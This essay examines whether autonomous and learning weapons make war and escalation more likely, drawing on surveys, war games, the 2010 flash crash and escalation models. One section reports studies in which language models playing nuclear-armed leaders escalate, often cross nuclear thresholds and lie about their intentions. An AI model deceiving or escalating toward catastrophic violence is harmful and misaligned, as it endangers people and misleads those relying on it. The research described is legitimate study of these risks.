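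The dissertation recommends that the United States use technology to improve its chances of winning and make its forces cheaper to mobilise, so that rivals believe its promise to defend the third country. This resembles the case in the last row of the table, except that a protector takes the defender's place. But a rival may not be able to tell whether a fleet of autonomous weapons will protect a neighbour or attack one.

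### Public support for attacks without casualties

If lower risk to soldiers makes war politically easier, people should be more likely to support an attack when they read that machines will carry it out. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015) tested this on more than 3,000 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

Each person read one of twelve versions of an invented news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack used drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops, and its purpose was to fight terrorists, punish a state for threatening oil shipments, stop mass killings or protect a government from being overthrown. Roughly 300 people read each version. They were assigned at random, so differences between the groups' answers should come from the stories and not from the readers.

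Readers expected the fewest American casualties from drone strikes and the most from ground troops. They also supported drone strikes more than ground attacks for all four purposes, and more than strikes by crewed aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. That exception fits poorly with the argument that drones would make it easier to rescue people from massacres.

The effect was small. On a scale from strong disapproval to strong approval, average support started just below "somewhat approve" and fell slightly as the risk to Americans increased. The difference in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as the difference between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that using drones might win majority support for a war when the public is almost evenly divided, but would not make an unpopular war popular.

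Even the small effect may not come from the drones. The drone story stated that no American personnel would be in danger. The aircraft story said only that the target was not believed to have weapons that could hit aircraft, and the story about ground troops did not mention risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence about casualties than about unmanned technology. This fits the argument that expecting fewer casualties makes it easier to start a conflict, but it also means that any other way of protecting soldiers might have a similar effect.

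People also care whether an attack will work. In polls from 2014 about bombing the Islamic State, Americans favoured drone strikes over strikes by crewed aircraft, but when a pollster offered a combination of the two, it was the most popular choice. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that people may have thought the combination more effective, though the pollster did not ask them why they chose it.

Most of this research is American. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) extended it with four surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, and reported preferences that broadly resemble American ones. By contrast, RAND found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario, and that moral arguments could influence them most. The survey may have missed a small effect,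 but it would be unwise to assume that a reaction found in several Western democracies holds in every country that might buy these weapons, especially where leaders have little to fear from voters.

These studies do not establish how much autonomy adds to the effect of remote control. Walsh and Schulzke argue that it should not reduce casualties further, because a drone pilot far from the battlefield is already safe. This is right for missions that a remotely piloted drone could fly. But a remote pilot needs a working radio link and can control only a few aircraft at a time. Autonomous weapons might replace infantry in a heavily jammed town, or let a few people launch thousands of drones. How many more casualties they spare the side using them depends on how many soldiers they replace that remotely piloted machines cannot, and none of these surveys measured that.

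Autonomy may also make people less willing to support using a weapon. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues studied public opinion on autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what participants read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk affected opinion similarly in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Overall support was highest in China.

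A government that promised voters a war without casualties could therefore lose some support if they also heard that the weapons often attacked the wrong vehicles. But the experiment covered views on using autonomous weapons, not whether people would back a war they would otherwise oppose. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a preprint based on 2,500 American respondents, is even further from that question because it concerns support for developing the weapons.

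### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Having fewer of its own people at risk may affect how a country responds to an incident, as well as whether it starts a conflict. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019, Iran shot down an American naval drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombs. President Trump pointed out that "we had nobody in the drone".

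These cases fit the idea that losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate, but they don't isolate that effect. The Russian jet was the second aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months, and Russia might have reacted more strongly to a second loss of any kind. Lin-Greenberg (2022) made a cleaner comparison in *Wargame of Drones* by running the same crisis several times and changing only the aircraft.

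He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. Each team played a planning staff at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft with a missile over an American ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. The teams had thirty minutes to agree on a response, while a note-taker recorded the discussion.

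All three teams that lost a crew proposed a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. This is probably not luck, despite the small number of teams. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams proposing strikes would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

The teams' discussions help explain this. People on teams that had lost a drone made jokes, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. That person's team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". Teams that had lost a drone still worried that doing nothing would invite another attack, and they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts, a higher state of alert or flights to demonstrate American air power. Teams that had lost a crew talked about deterring further attacks and bringing home the bodies, and two of them planned to send forces into Katunia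 to do so.

The loss of the crewed aircraft also involved four deaths, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of having a crew. Lin-Greenberg partly addressed this in a survey of 158 American military officers that also included versions where the pilot was captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose stronger responses after the loss of a crewed aircraft than after the loss of an uncrewed one, even when the pilot survived, so putting a person in danger seems to matter in itself.

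Restraint in four teams does not show that drone losses are unlikely to cause escalation. If one drone loss in three led to strikes, all four teams would still hold back about 20% of the time. The players were all American and faced no live opponent who might shoot down another aircraft the next day. They were also military planners, while civilians usually decide whether to go to war. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if attacks on drones continue, particularly in states with few drones.

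Restraint can also encourage attacks. In another war game, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they think the rival will not retaliate. A state may also fly drones on missions for which it would not risk a crew. As an invented example, suppose a state flies 100 crewed missions a year, loses 1% of the aircraft and retaliates with strikes after half of the losses. It would retaliate once every two years on average. If it instead flew 400 drone missions a year, lost 3% of the drones and retaliated after 5% of the losses, it would retaliate about three times every five years. That is slightly more often than before, because the twelvefold increase in losses outweighs the tenfold drop in the chance of retaliation after each loss.

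The survey and war game findings are therefore compatible. Unmanned systems may make leaders more willing to use some force but less likely to escalate after a loss. Whether the world becomes more violent depends on the size of each effect, and neither Walsh and Schulzke's surveys nor Lin-Greenberg's games measured both.

The restraint should carry over fairly well when somebody shoots down an autonomous weapon, because it has no crew either, but not when the weapon attacks people. If the loitering drone destroys a convoy and kills twenty soldiers, the other side has twenty deaths to avenge, no matter how few people its opponent risked.

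### What learning may add

Nobody has tested whether weapons that learn in the field make leaders more willing to fight than weapons that don't. The most direct way they could do so is by continuing to work as conditions change, so that an army needs fewer soldiers to take over from them and its expected costs fall a little further. But the effect on the chance of war may be small. If existing drones have already cut the attacker's cost in the bargaining model to 0.1, and learning lowers it to 0.09, the chance of war rises only from 37.5% to about 38.8%.

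Misplaced confidence could have a much larger effect. Suppose the attacker's real chance of winning is 50%, as the defender knows, but the attacker's leaders believe it is 60% because they have seen impressive results from their weapons. They add ten points to their demand, and the defender refuses it more often than they expect. The chance of war becomes

1/2 − c/(2b) + e/b

where e is the overestimate. With c at 0.2, b at 0.4 and e at 0.1, it doubles from 25% to 50%. An error of ten percentage points about who would win does slightly more harm here than a cut of three-quarters in the attacker's cost.

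A learning weapon could easily produce such an error. Software that scores its own strikes may record more and more successes while it destroys fewer tanks, and because the weapon keeps changing, the record describes earlier versions of it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that secret programmes leave fewer people able to check how well a weapon works, so leaders may overestimate it. In their 2025 paper with Lushenko, Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that policymakers may also overestimate AI weapons because they fear investing too little in them. These arguments about leaders are not based on evidence from leaders themselves.

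The most closely related research is on software that helps governments decide whether to go to war. A policy report from the Australian National University (ANU, 2025) warns that officials may accept the software's output without question, use their own judgement less and have no way to see how it reached its answer. A leader could trust a weapon's success rate just as uncritically. But a leader who trusts software's advice about whether to fight could still have little confidence in a particular weapon.

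Leaders might instead be wary of a weapon whose behaviour they can't predict. A general who cannot say what the drones will attack next week may advise against sending them near a tense border. In the bargaining model, this wariness works like an extra cost of war. If the attacker's cost has fallen to 0.05 but its leaders add 0.1 for the risk of an embarrassing mistake, the chance of war drops from 44% to 31%. The study by Rosendorf and colleagues supports a small part of this, because it found that members of the public respond to the risk of mistaken attacks. It did not test a weapon that changes in service, and a president or a general may react differently from the public.

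Leaders' wariness would also depend on what they know. Soldiers who have watched the drones misidentify tractors may be cautious, while a minister who sees only a rising success rate is not. Learning in the field could then make leaders more willing to use the weapons even as the operators grow more reluctant.

Learning also gives a state a reason to want some fighting, because combat improves its weapons and the data may be valuable to an army preparing for a larger war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that states will seek out conflicts to test AI weapons. If the attacker in the model valued the data from a war at 0.05, its net cost would fall from 0.2 to 0.15 and the chance of war would rise from 25% to 31%. This effect is also untested, and states have easier ways to get data, such as the labelled combat images that Ukraine offers its allies.

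Finally, a leader may find it easier to use force if someone or something else can take the blame. Unmanned weapons already make it easier to hide an operation. Lin-Greenberg notes that a government can disavow the loss of a drone in a way it cannot when the enemy holds a prisoner or a body. He supports this with historical cases, not with his games, in which every team knew what had happened and who had done it.

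If a drone learns in the field, the government that owns it can also admit that the drone was its own but claim that nobody ordered the strike, because the software had changed by itself. To check this, investigators would need the version of the software that was running at the time, which only that government may have.

Blaming the weapon would not remove the state's legal responsibility, but it could make a strike less politically damaging for a leader who wanted one. It could also help to end a crisis, since a rival that would rather not retaliate can accept the explanation and demand compensation instead. The more often governments used this excuse, the less anyone would believe it, even when it was true. Researchers could test its effect with a war game like Lin-Greenberg's, in which every team suffers the same attack but some are told that a general ordered it, some that a non-learning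 weapon malfunctioned, and some that a weapon had learned the wrong target. None of the studies described here has made that comparison.

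## Whether opposing autonomous systems escalate a crisis

A small clash can grow into a war even when leaders on both sides want to avoid one, and autonomous weapons could contribute in three ways. One side's weapon could malfunction, and the other side could mistake the result for a deliberate attack. Two systems could react to each other faster than people can step in. Commanders could also hand over more decisions to software because they fear being slower than the enemy.

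In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something it did not mean to do, such as through a technical fault. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose without realising that the other side will see the act as escalation. A learning weapon fits neither description neatly. If the loitering drone has learned to classify customs lorries as armoured vehicles and destroys one across the border, nothing has broken and the crew's order was ordinary, but nobody intended the strike.

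### A malfunction that looks like an attack

A country whose lorry is hit by a neighbour's drone has to guess whether the strike was deliberate. Suppose that in a tense week there is a 1% chance that the neighbour attacks on purpose and a 1% chance that one of its drones makes a mistake that looks the same. After a strike, the chance that it was deliberate is about one half. If learning in the field makes such mistakes four times as common, that chance falls to about one fifth.

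Frequent mistakes therefore make each strike easier to excuse, as long as the victim knows how often they happen. But the chance of a strike in any week has risen from about 2% to 5%, and a victim that always retaliates would now be four times as likely to retaliate for a mistaken strike.

According to Horowitz and colleagues, accidents have often raised tension between countries but have not led to escalation. This is a good reason not to assume that one stray drone would start a war. However, the record comes mostly from times when people decided how to respond and could first ask what had happened. A country that owns a learning weapon may not have an answer ready. If it doesn't know what its drones have learned, it can't truthfully promise that the mistake won't happen again.

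### Replies that grow or shrink

Suppose two fleets of drones patrol opposite sides of a border, and each answers an attack with one of its own. The reply ratio, r, is the force of a reply divided by the force of the attack it answers. If both sides have the same ratio, the nth reply has rⁿ times the force of the first attack.

| Reply ratio | Tenth reply, compared with the first attack | Thirtieth reply | First attack and ten replies added together |
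|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 6.9 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 237 | 32 |

If each reply has 1.2 times the force of the attack before it, the tenth reply has about six times the force of the first attack. If each has 0.9 times the force, the exchange is dying out by the tenth reply, which has about a third of the original force, but the two sides have together done nearly seven times the damage of the first attack.

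If people take a day to approve each reply, ten replies take ten days, and leaders can see the exchange growing. Software that replies every ten seconds sends thirty replies in five minutes, so a general who needs that long to learn of the clash and order a halt would be too late to stop most of them. Real fleets would run out of drones well before they reached 237 times the original force, so the exchange might end because one side had none left to send.

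The two sides can have different ratios, and the exchange fades if the product of the two is below 1. If one side replies at 1.2 and the other at 0.8, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.96, so the exchange slowly fades. One restrained army can therefore stop the growth by itself, as long as the other is only reacting.

Armies could also escalate a crisis even if their software is designed to de-escalate it. Suppose both sides program their drones to reply with 0.9 times the force used against them, but their sensors overestimate each attack by a third, perhaps by counting decoys or debris as drones. Each reply is then 0.9 × 4/3, or 1.2, times as strong as the attack it answers, so the attacks grow.

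Nobody has measured a reply ratio for real weapons. It would probably result from many smaller rules, such as how many drones to send at each launcher, and no engineer would set it directly.

### How learning could change the ratio

A learning weapon's ratio could go up or down depending on how long a period its developers score. If they score it on how quickly the enemy stops firing, it might raise its ratio, because a heavy reply destroys the nearest enemy drones and the next few minutes are quiet. The software records a success, but the enemy may launch a larger counterattack an hour later, after the scoring period has ended. If the score were based on the army's own losses over a whole day, the same software might learn that smaller replies end the fighting sooner.

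Suppose both sides start by replying with 0.95 times the force they last received, and learning adds 0.02 to this ratio after each reply. The force falls for the first three replies, to 0.91 times the original, so the exchange seems to be ending. By the tenth reply it is about 1.5 times the original, and by the twentieth about twelve times. Testers who assumed the ratio would stay at 0.95 would have predicted a fall to about a third of the original by the twentieth reply. If both sides instead start at 1.2 and learning subtracts 0.02 after each reply, the force peaks at 2.8 times the original around the tenth reply and then declines.

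Learning may be too slow to change the ratio that much within minutes, but the same drift could happen between border clashes.

Two fixed systems can also have a ratio of 1.2, but it stays the same, so each army could estimate it from a few clashes. With learning weapons, neither army can test against the software it will meet. The enemy's current model is secret, a captured drone contains only an old version, and the enemy's software keeps adapting to what the first army does. If two fleets each have 1,000 drones that have learned separately, there are a million possible pairings. Two rivals could in principle exchange copies for a joint test, but Turkey's insistence in Geneva that states need not share source code or training data suggests they would resist the idea. The copies would also be out of date within days because the weapons keep learning.

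### RAND's war game

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND describe a war game about decisions made at machine speed. Yuna Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the game was set in a future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had autonomous systems.

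The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said that the machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. The fighting grew until it killed people, and Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that". Her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, which would fit the restraint Lin-Greenberg found after the loss of a drone.

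Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show determination. This could be dangerous, because a government that raised autonomy to look determined in a crisis would be removing people from decisions when it most needed them. The signal may also fail, since a drone usually looks the same from outside whether or not a person has to approve its attacks. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

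RAND called the research exploratory. It consisted of one game, whose design determined how the imagined machines behaved, and the same players did not replay the crisis without autonomous weapons. The game therefore shows how machine speed could cause escalation, but not how often it would. RAND's published findings concern speed and autonomy in general and don't distinguish weapons that learn from those that don't.

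### The stock market crash of 2010

In the financial markets' flash crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs reacted to each other too quickly for people to keep up. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 9% that day in an episode lasting 36 minutes, according to *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021). Analysts who fear something similar in war sometimes call it a "flash war" after the crash, a term that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses.

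*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports an investigation by the staff of two American regulators, the CFTC and SEC. According to passages quoted in Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010), a program instructed to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows an index of American shares, sold about 35,000 of them in thirteen minutes. Fast trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other, and the price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

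*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) concludes that these fast traders did not start the crash but made it worse. *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) models them as passing on only part of what they bought, so each round was smaller than the one before. If they passed on 90% each time, the volume would shrink by 19% per round trip, but the rounds would total about five times the original sale. Similarly, a border exchange with a ratio below 1 could still do a lot of damage before it died out.

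At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and the price began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Five seconds is too short for people to confer, so the pause seems to have worked by breaking the chain of reactions. But it covered only one market, and a second shortage of buyers was developing at about the same time. Few other trading venues had such safeguards, and many traders watched a combined price feed that did not show which venues had stopped. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that official advisers later said the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event.

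*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the analogy to autonomous weapons and warns that they could escalate violence before anyone can intervene. The comparison is good evidence that separately designed programs can form a loop that none of their owners wanted. *Dynamic Coupling and Market Instability* (2020) adds that such a loop may go unnoticed for a long time, until it becomes strong, as in the example where learning slowly raises the ratio above 1.

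A stock exchange can stop all its traders at once, but two opposing armies have no equivalent body between them, and neither will be sure that the other has really paused. Traders also act thousands of times a second on prices that everyone can see, whereas drones have to fly somewhere and find a target first, so they would react to each other more slowly. But even five minutes of fighting can cause deaths, which are irreversible, while share prices can recover in an afternoon.

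### Language models playing nuclear crises

Other research uses simulations that put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the role of national leaders. Unlike a weapon that learns in combat, the language model picks from descriptions of actions, often without a time limit, and its parameters stay fixed during the game even if the researchers remind it of earlier turns. These simulations are therefore most useful for understanding software that might advise leaders, and they provide only a little evidence about how two drone fleets would react to each other.

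In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran an early set of games among invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models in these games escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some fell into arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from about thirty actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie about them.

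In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the line on Payne's scale for using tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons. This may overstate actual use, because some actions above that line were only threats of a larger strike. After an action at the nuclear level, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. None of the models chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

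GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical line in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

Payne also built in random accidents that replaced a model's chosen action with a harsher one, and only the affected model knew it was an accident. At least one happened in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 twice chose a severe nuclear step short of all-out war, and both times an accident turned it into all-out war. A malfunction is thus most dangerous when the two sides have already escalated so far that one more step can mean all-out war. But Payne set how often accidents happened and made every one an escalation, so his results don't measure how likely such an outcome is.

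Jensen and colleagues asked eight models single questions instead of having them play a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and the wording. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers.

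Part of the gap between under 2% and 95% comes from what the researchers counted. An average game in Payne's tournament had about sixteen turns, or about 31 choices by the two sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one use. Real choices in a crisis are not independent, and one side's use probably makes the other's more likely, which would change the figure.

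The same model often changed its answer when Jensen and colleagues repeated a question. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. They had no human answers for comparison, so the results don't show whether the models were more aggressive than people.

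Even the language of the question can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game where one of two invented countries had nuclear weapons, and changed only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Launching destroyed the opponent and won the game outright, so a model that launched may have been following the game's rules closely and might not recommend a strike in a real crisis.

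In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that such rules explain much of the escalation. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again after one of them, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and say they cannot tell whether the goals, the free choice of moves or something in the models explains why their results differ from Payne's.

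This is only partly reassuring for weapons. A drone always has an objective because someone gives it a mission. An order such as "clear this area of armoured vehicles" is closer to Red's explicit instruction than to a country choosing its own goals. If objectives do cause escalation, armies would need to be especially careful about what they score their learning weapons on.

### Giving up decisions to keep up

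Suppose a person in one army takes a minute to approve each response by its drones, while the enemy's software responds in ten seconds. The enemy can act six times for each time the first army acts. The first army's commander switches the drones to automatic, and the enemy removes its own remaining checks because it has lost its advantage. The two armies are now equally fast, as they would have been if both had kept a person in charge, but nobody on either side can stop a mistake.

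*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same pressure on a larger scale, where a race in military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. This pressure could also lead an army that tests each learned update for two days to shorten the test to an hour, then skip it, because it believes the enemy's drones learn overnight.

Armies have a strong reason to resist handing decisions to autonomous systems, because a commander who does so also loses control over where the fighting goes. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to be among the first to adopt machine learning for dangerous tasks, particularly nuclear ones. They expected states that feared losing their ability to strike back to be the most willing to accept risky automation. Outside nuclear forces, there are now signs of less caution, such as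 the statement in the new American targeting doctrine that future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

Sceptics can also point out that people escalate. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), a human team threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations and sent escorts with ships through the strait. The AI's recommendations in the same crisis were more defensive. However, Jensen and colleagues cite a US–China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, so whether people or AI escalate more is unsettled. The comparison also leaves out part of the concern about speed, because even an aggressive commander who takes an hour to decide gives others that time to object.

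### What happens to nuclear forces

Nuclear powers deter each other partly because each could strike back after an attack. Autonomous weapons could weaken that ability even if they carry no nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that they might destroy command centres and nuclear weapons especially quickly. Horowitz and colleagues note that uncrewed vessels could follow and attack submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

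Suppose a country has ten such submarines at sea, and an enemy has a 50% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is about one in a thousand. If the chance of finding each one is 90%, the chance of finding all ten rises to about 35%. Learning across a fleet would also make the searches less independent, because once one vessel had learned what a submarine sounds like, the others could use that knowledge.

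Even after finding the submarines, an attacker would have to track all ten at once and destroy them before any could fire. Horowitz and colleagues caution that this need for up-to-the-minute information limits what AI can add. But the fear of losing the submarines may cause harm before anyone is able to destroy them, because a country that believes its forces are vulnerable may put them on higher alert or use them early in a crisis. A state that falls behind in conventional autonomous weapons may also rely more heavily on its nuclear weapons.

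In research on deterrence for the US Air Force, RAND found that a single technology usually contributes to a failure of deterrence but is rarely the main cause. The risk was greatest where several technologies together worsened older problems. This suggests that learning weapons alone are unlikely to cause a nuclear crisis, but an exchange of drone attacks could coincide with jammed communications and a threat to submarines.

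Horowitz and colleagues think some automation could make nuclear forces safer, because it could reduce accidents and give leaders more time, for example by processing warnings faster. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the argument that hypersonic missiles and other new weapons leave too little time to respond, so more automation could keep retaliation credible. But it reports that nearly all scholars, including relative optimists, see substantial risk in removing people from decisions about nuclear use. It also reports that early-warning systems gave false alarms several times during the Cold War.

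### Limits, hotlines and pledges

An army can build a limit into its own weapons without anyone else's agreement. For example, a separate program could require a person's approval for any reply more than twice as heavy as the first attack. At a reply ratio of 1.2, this rule would stop the exchange at the fourth reply, after forty seconds. A rule that allowed each reply to be up to 25% heavier than the attack before it would never stop the exchange.

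A fixed cap also limits escalation if only one side has it. If an army never sends more than ten drones at once, an enemy that replies with 1.2 times as many never sends more than twelve. The cap fails against an enemy that is attacking deliberately and can exploit the limit. Commanders can't always tell a deliberate attack from an automatic reply, so they may want a switch that removes the cap, and they are most likely to use it in a crisis.

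A hotline helps more with a malfunction than with a fast exchange. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. If it takes five minutes to reach the right person, software that replies every ten seconds will already have replied thirty times, though the call could still stop the next round. If a learning weapon malfunctions and strikes, its owner may not be able to explain why for days. The owner's most useful message would then be that it has grounded the whole fleet, which the other side can check by watching the sky.

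Distance also gives people more time. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour takes twenty minutes to cross an empty strip fifty kilometres wide, which is long enough for people to talk, but a missile at 900 kilometres an hour takes just over three. The non-binding text that states adopted in Geneva concerns each state's own missions and does not establish empty zones between rivals.

Rivals could also agree on recognisable signals, such as a radio code that means a drone is only observing or is flying home. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972, under which their warships signal what they are doing and do not simulate attacks on each other. Software rather than people would have to read the new signals, and a learning weapon might learn to ignore the code if an enemy once used it as a trick. Developers would therefore have to keep the response to the code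 in a fixed program outside the learned model, and accept that the enemy might exploit it.

Keeping nuclear decisions with people has the widest stated support of these measures. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having made some such commitment.

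These pledges are statements of policy, and they don't all commit states to the same thing. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that states still lack a shared understanding of terms such as "human control" and "human in the loop". In July 2026 the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* called the principle of human control necessary but "woefully insufficient". A president can keep the final decision and still depend on automated warnings, which people tend to trust too much. The pledges also don't cover conventional drones, and a fast exchange between opposing drones could leave a president only minutes to decide.
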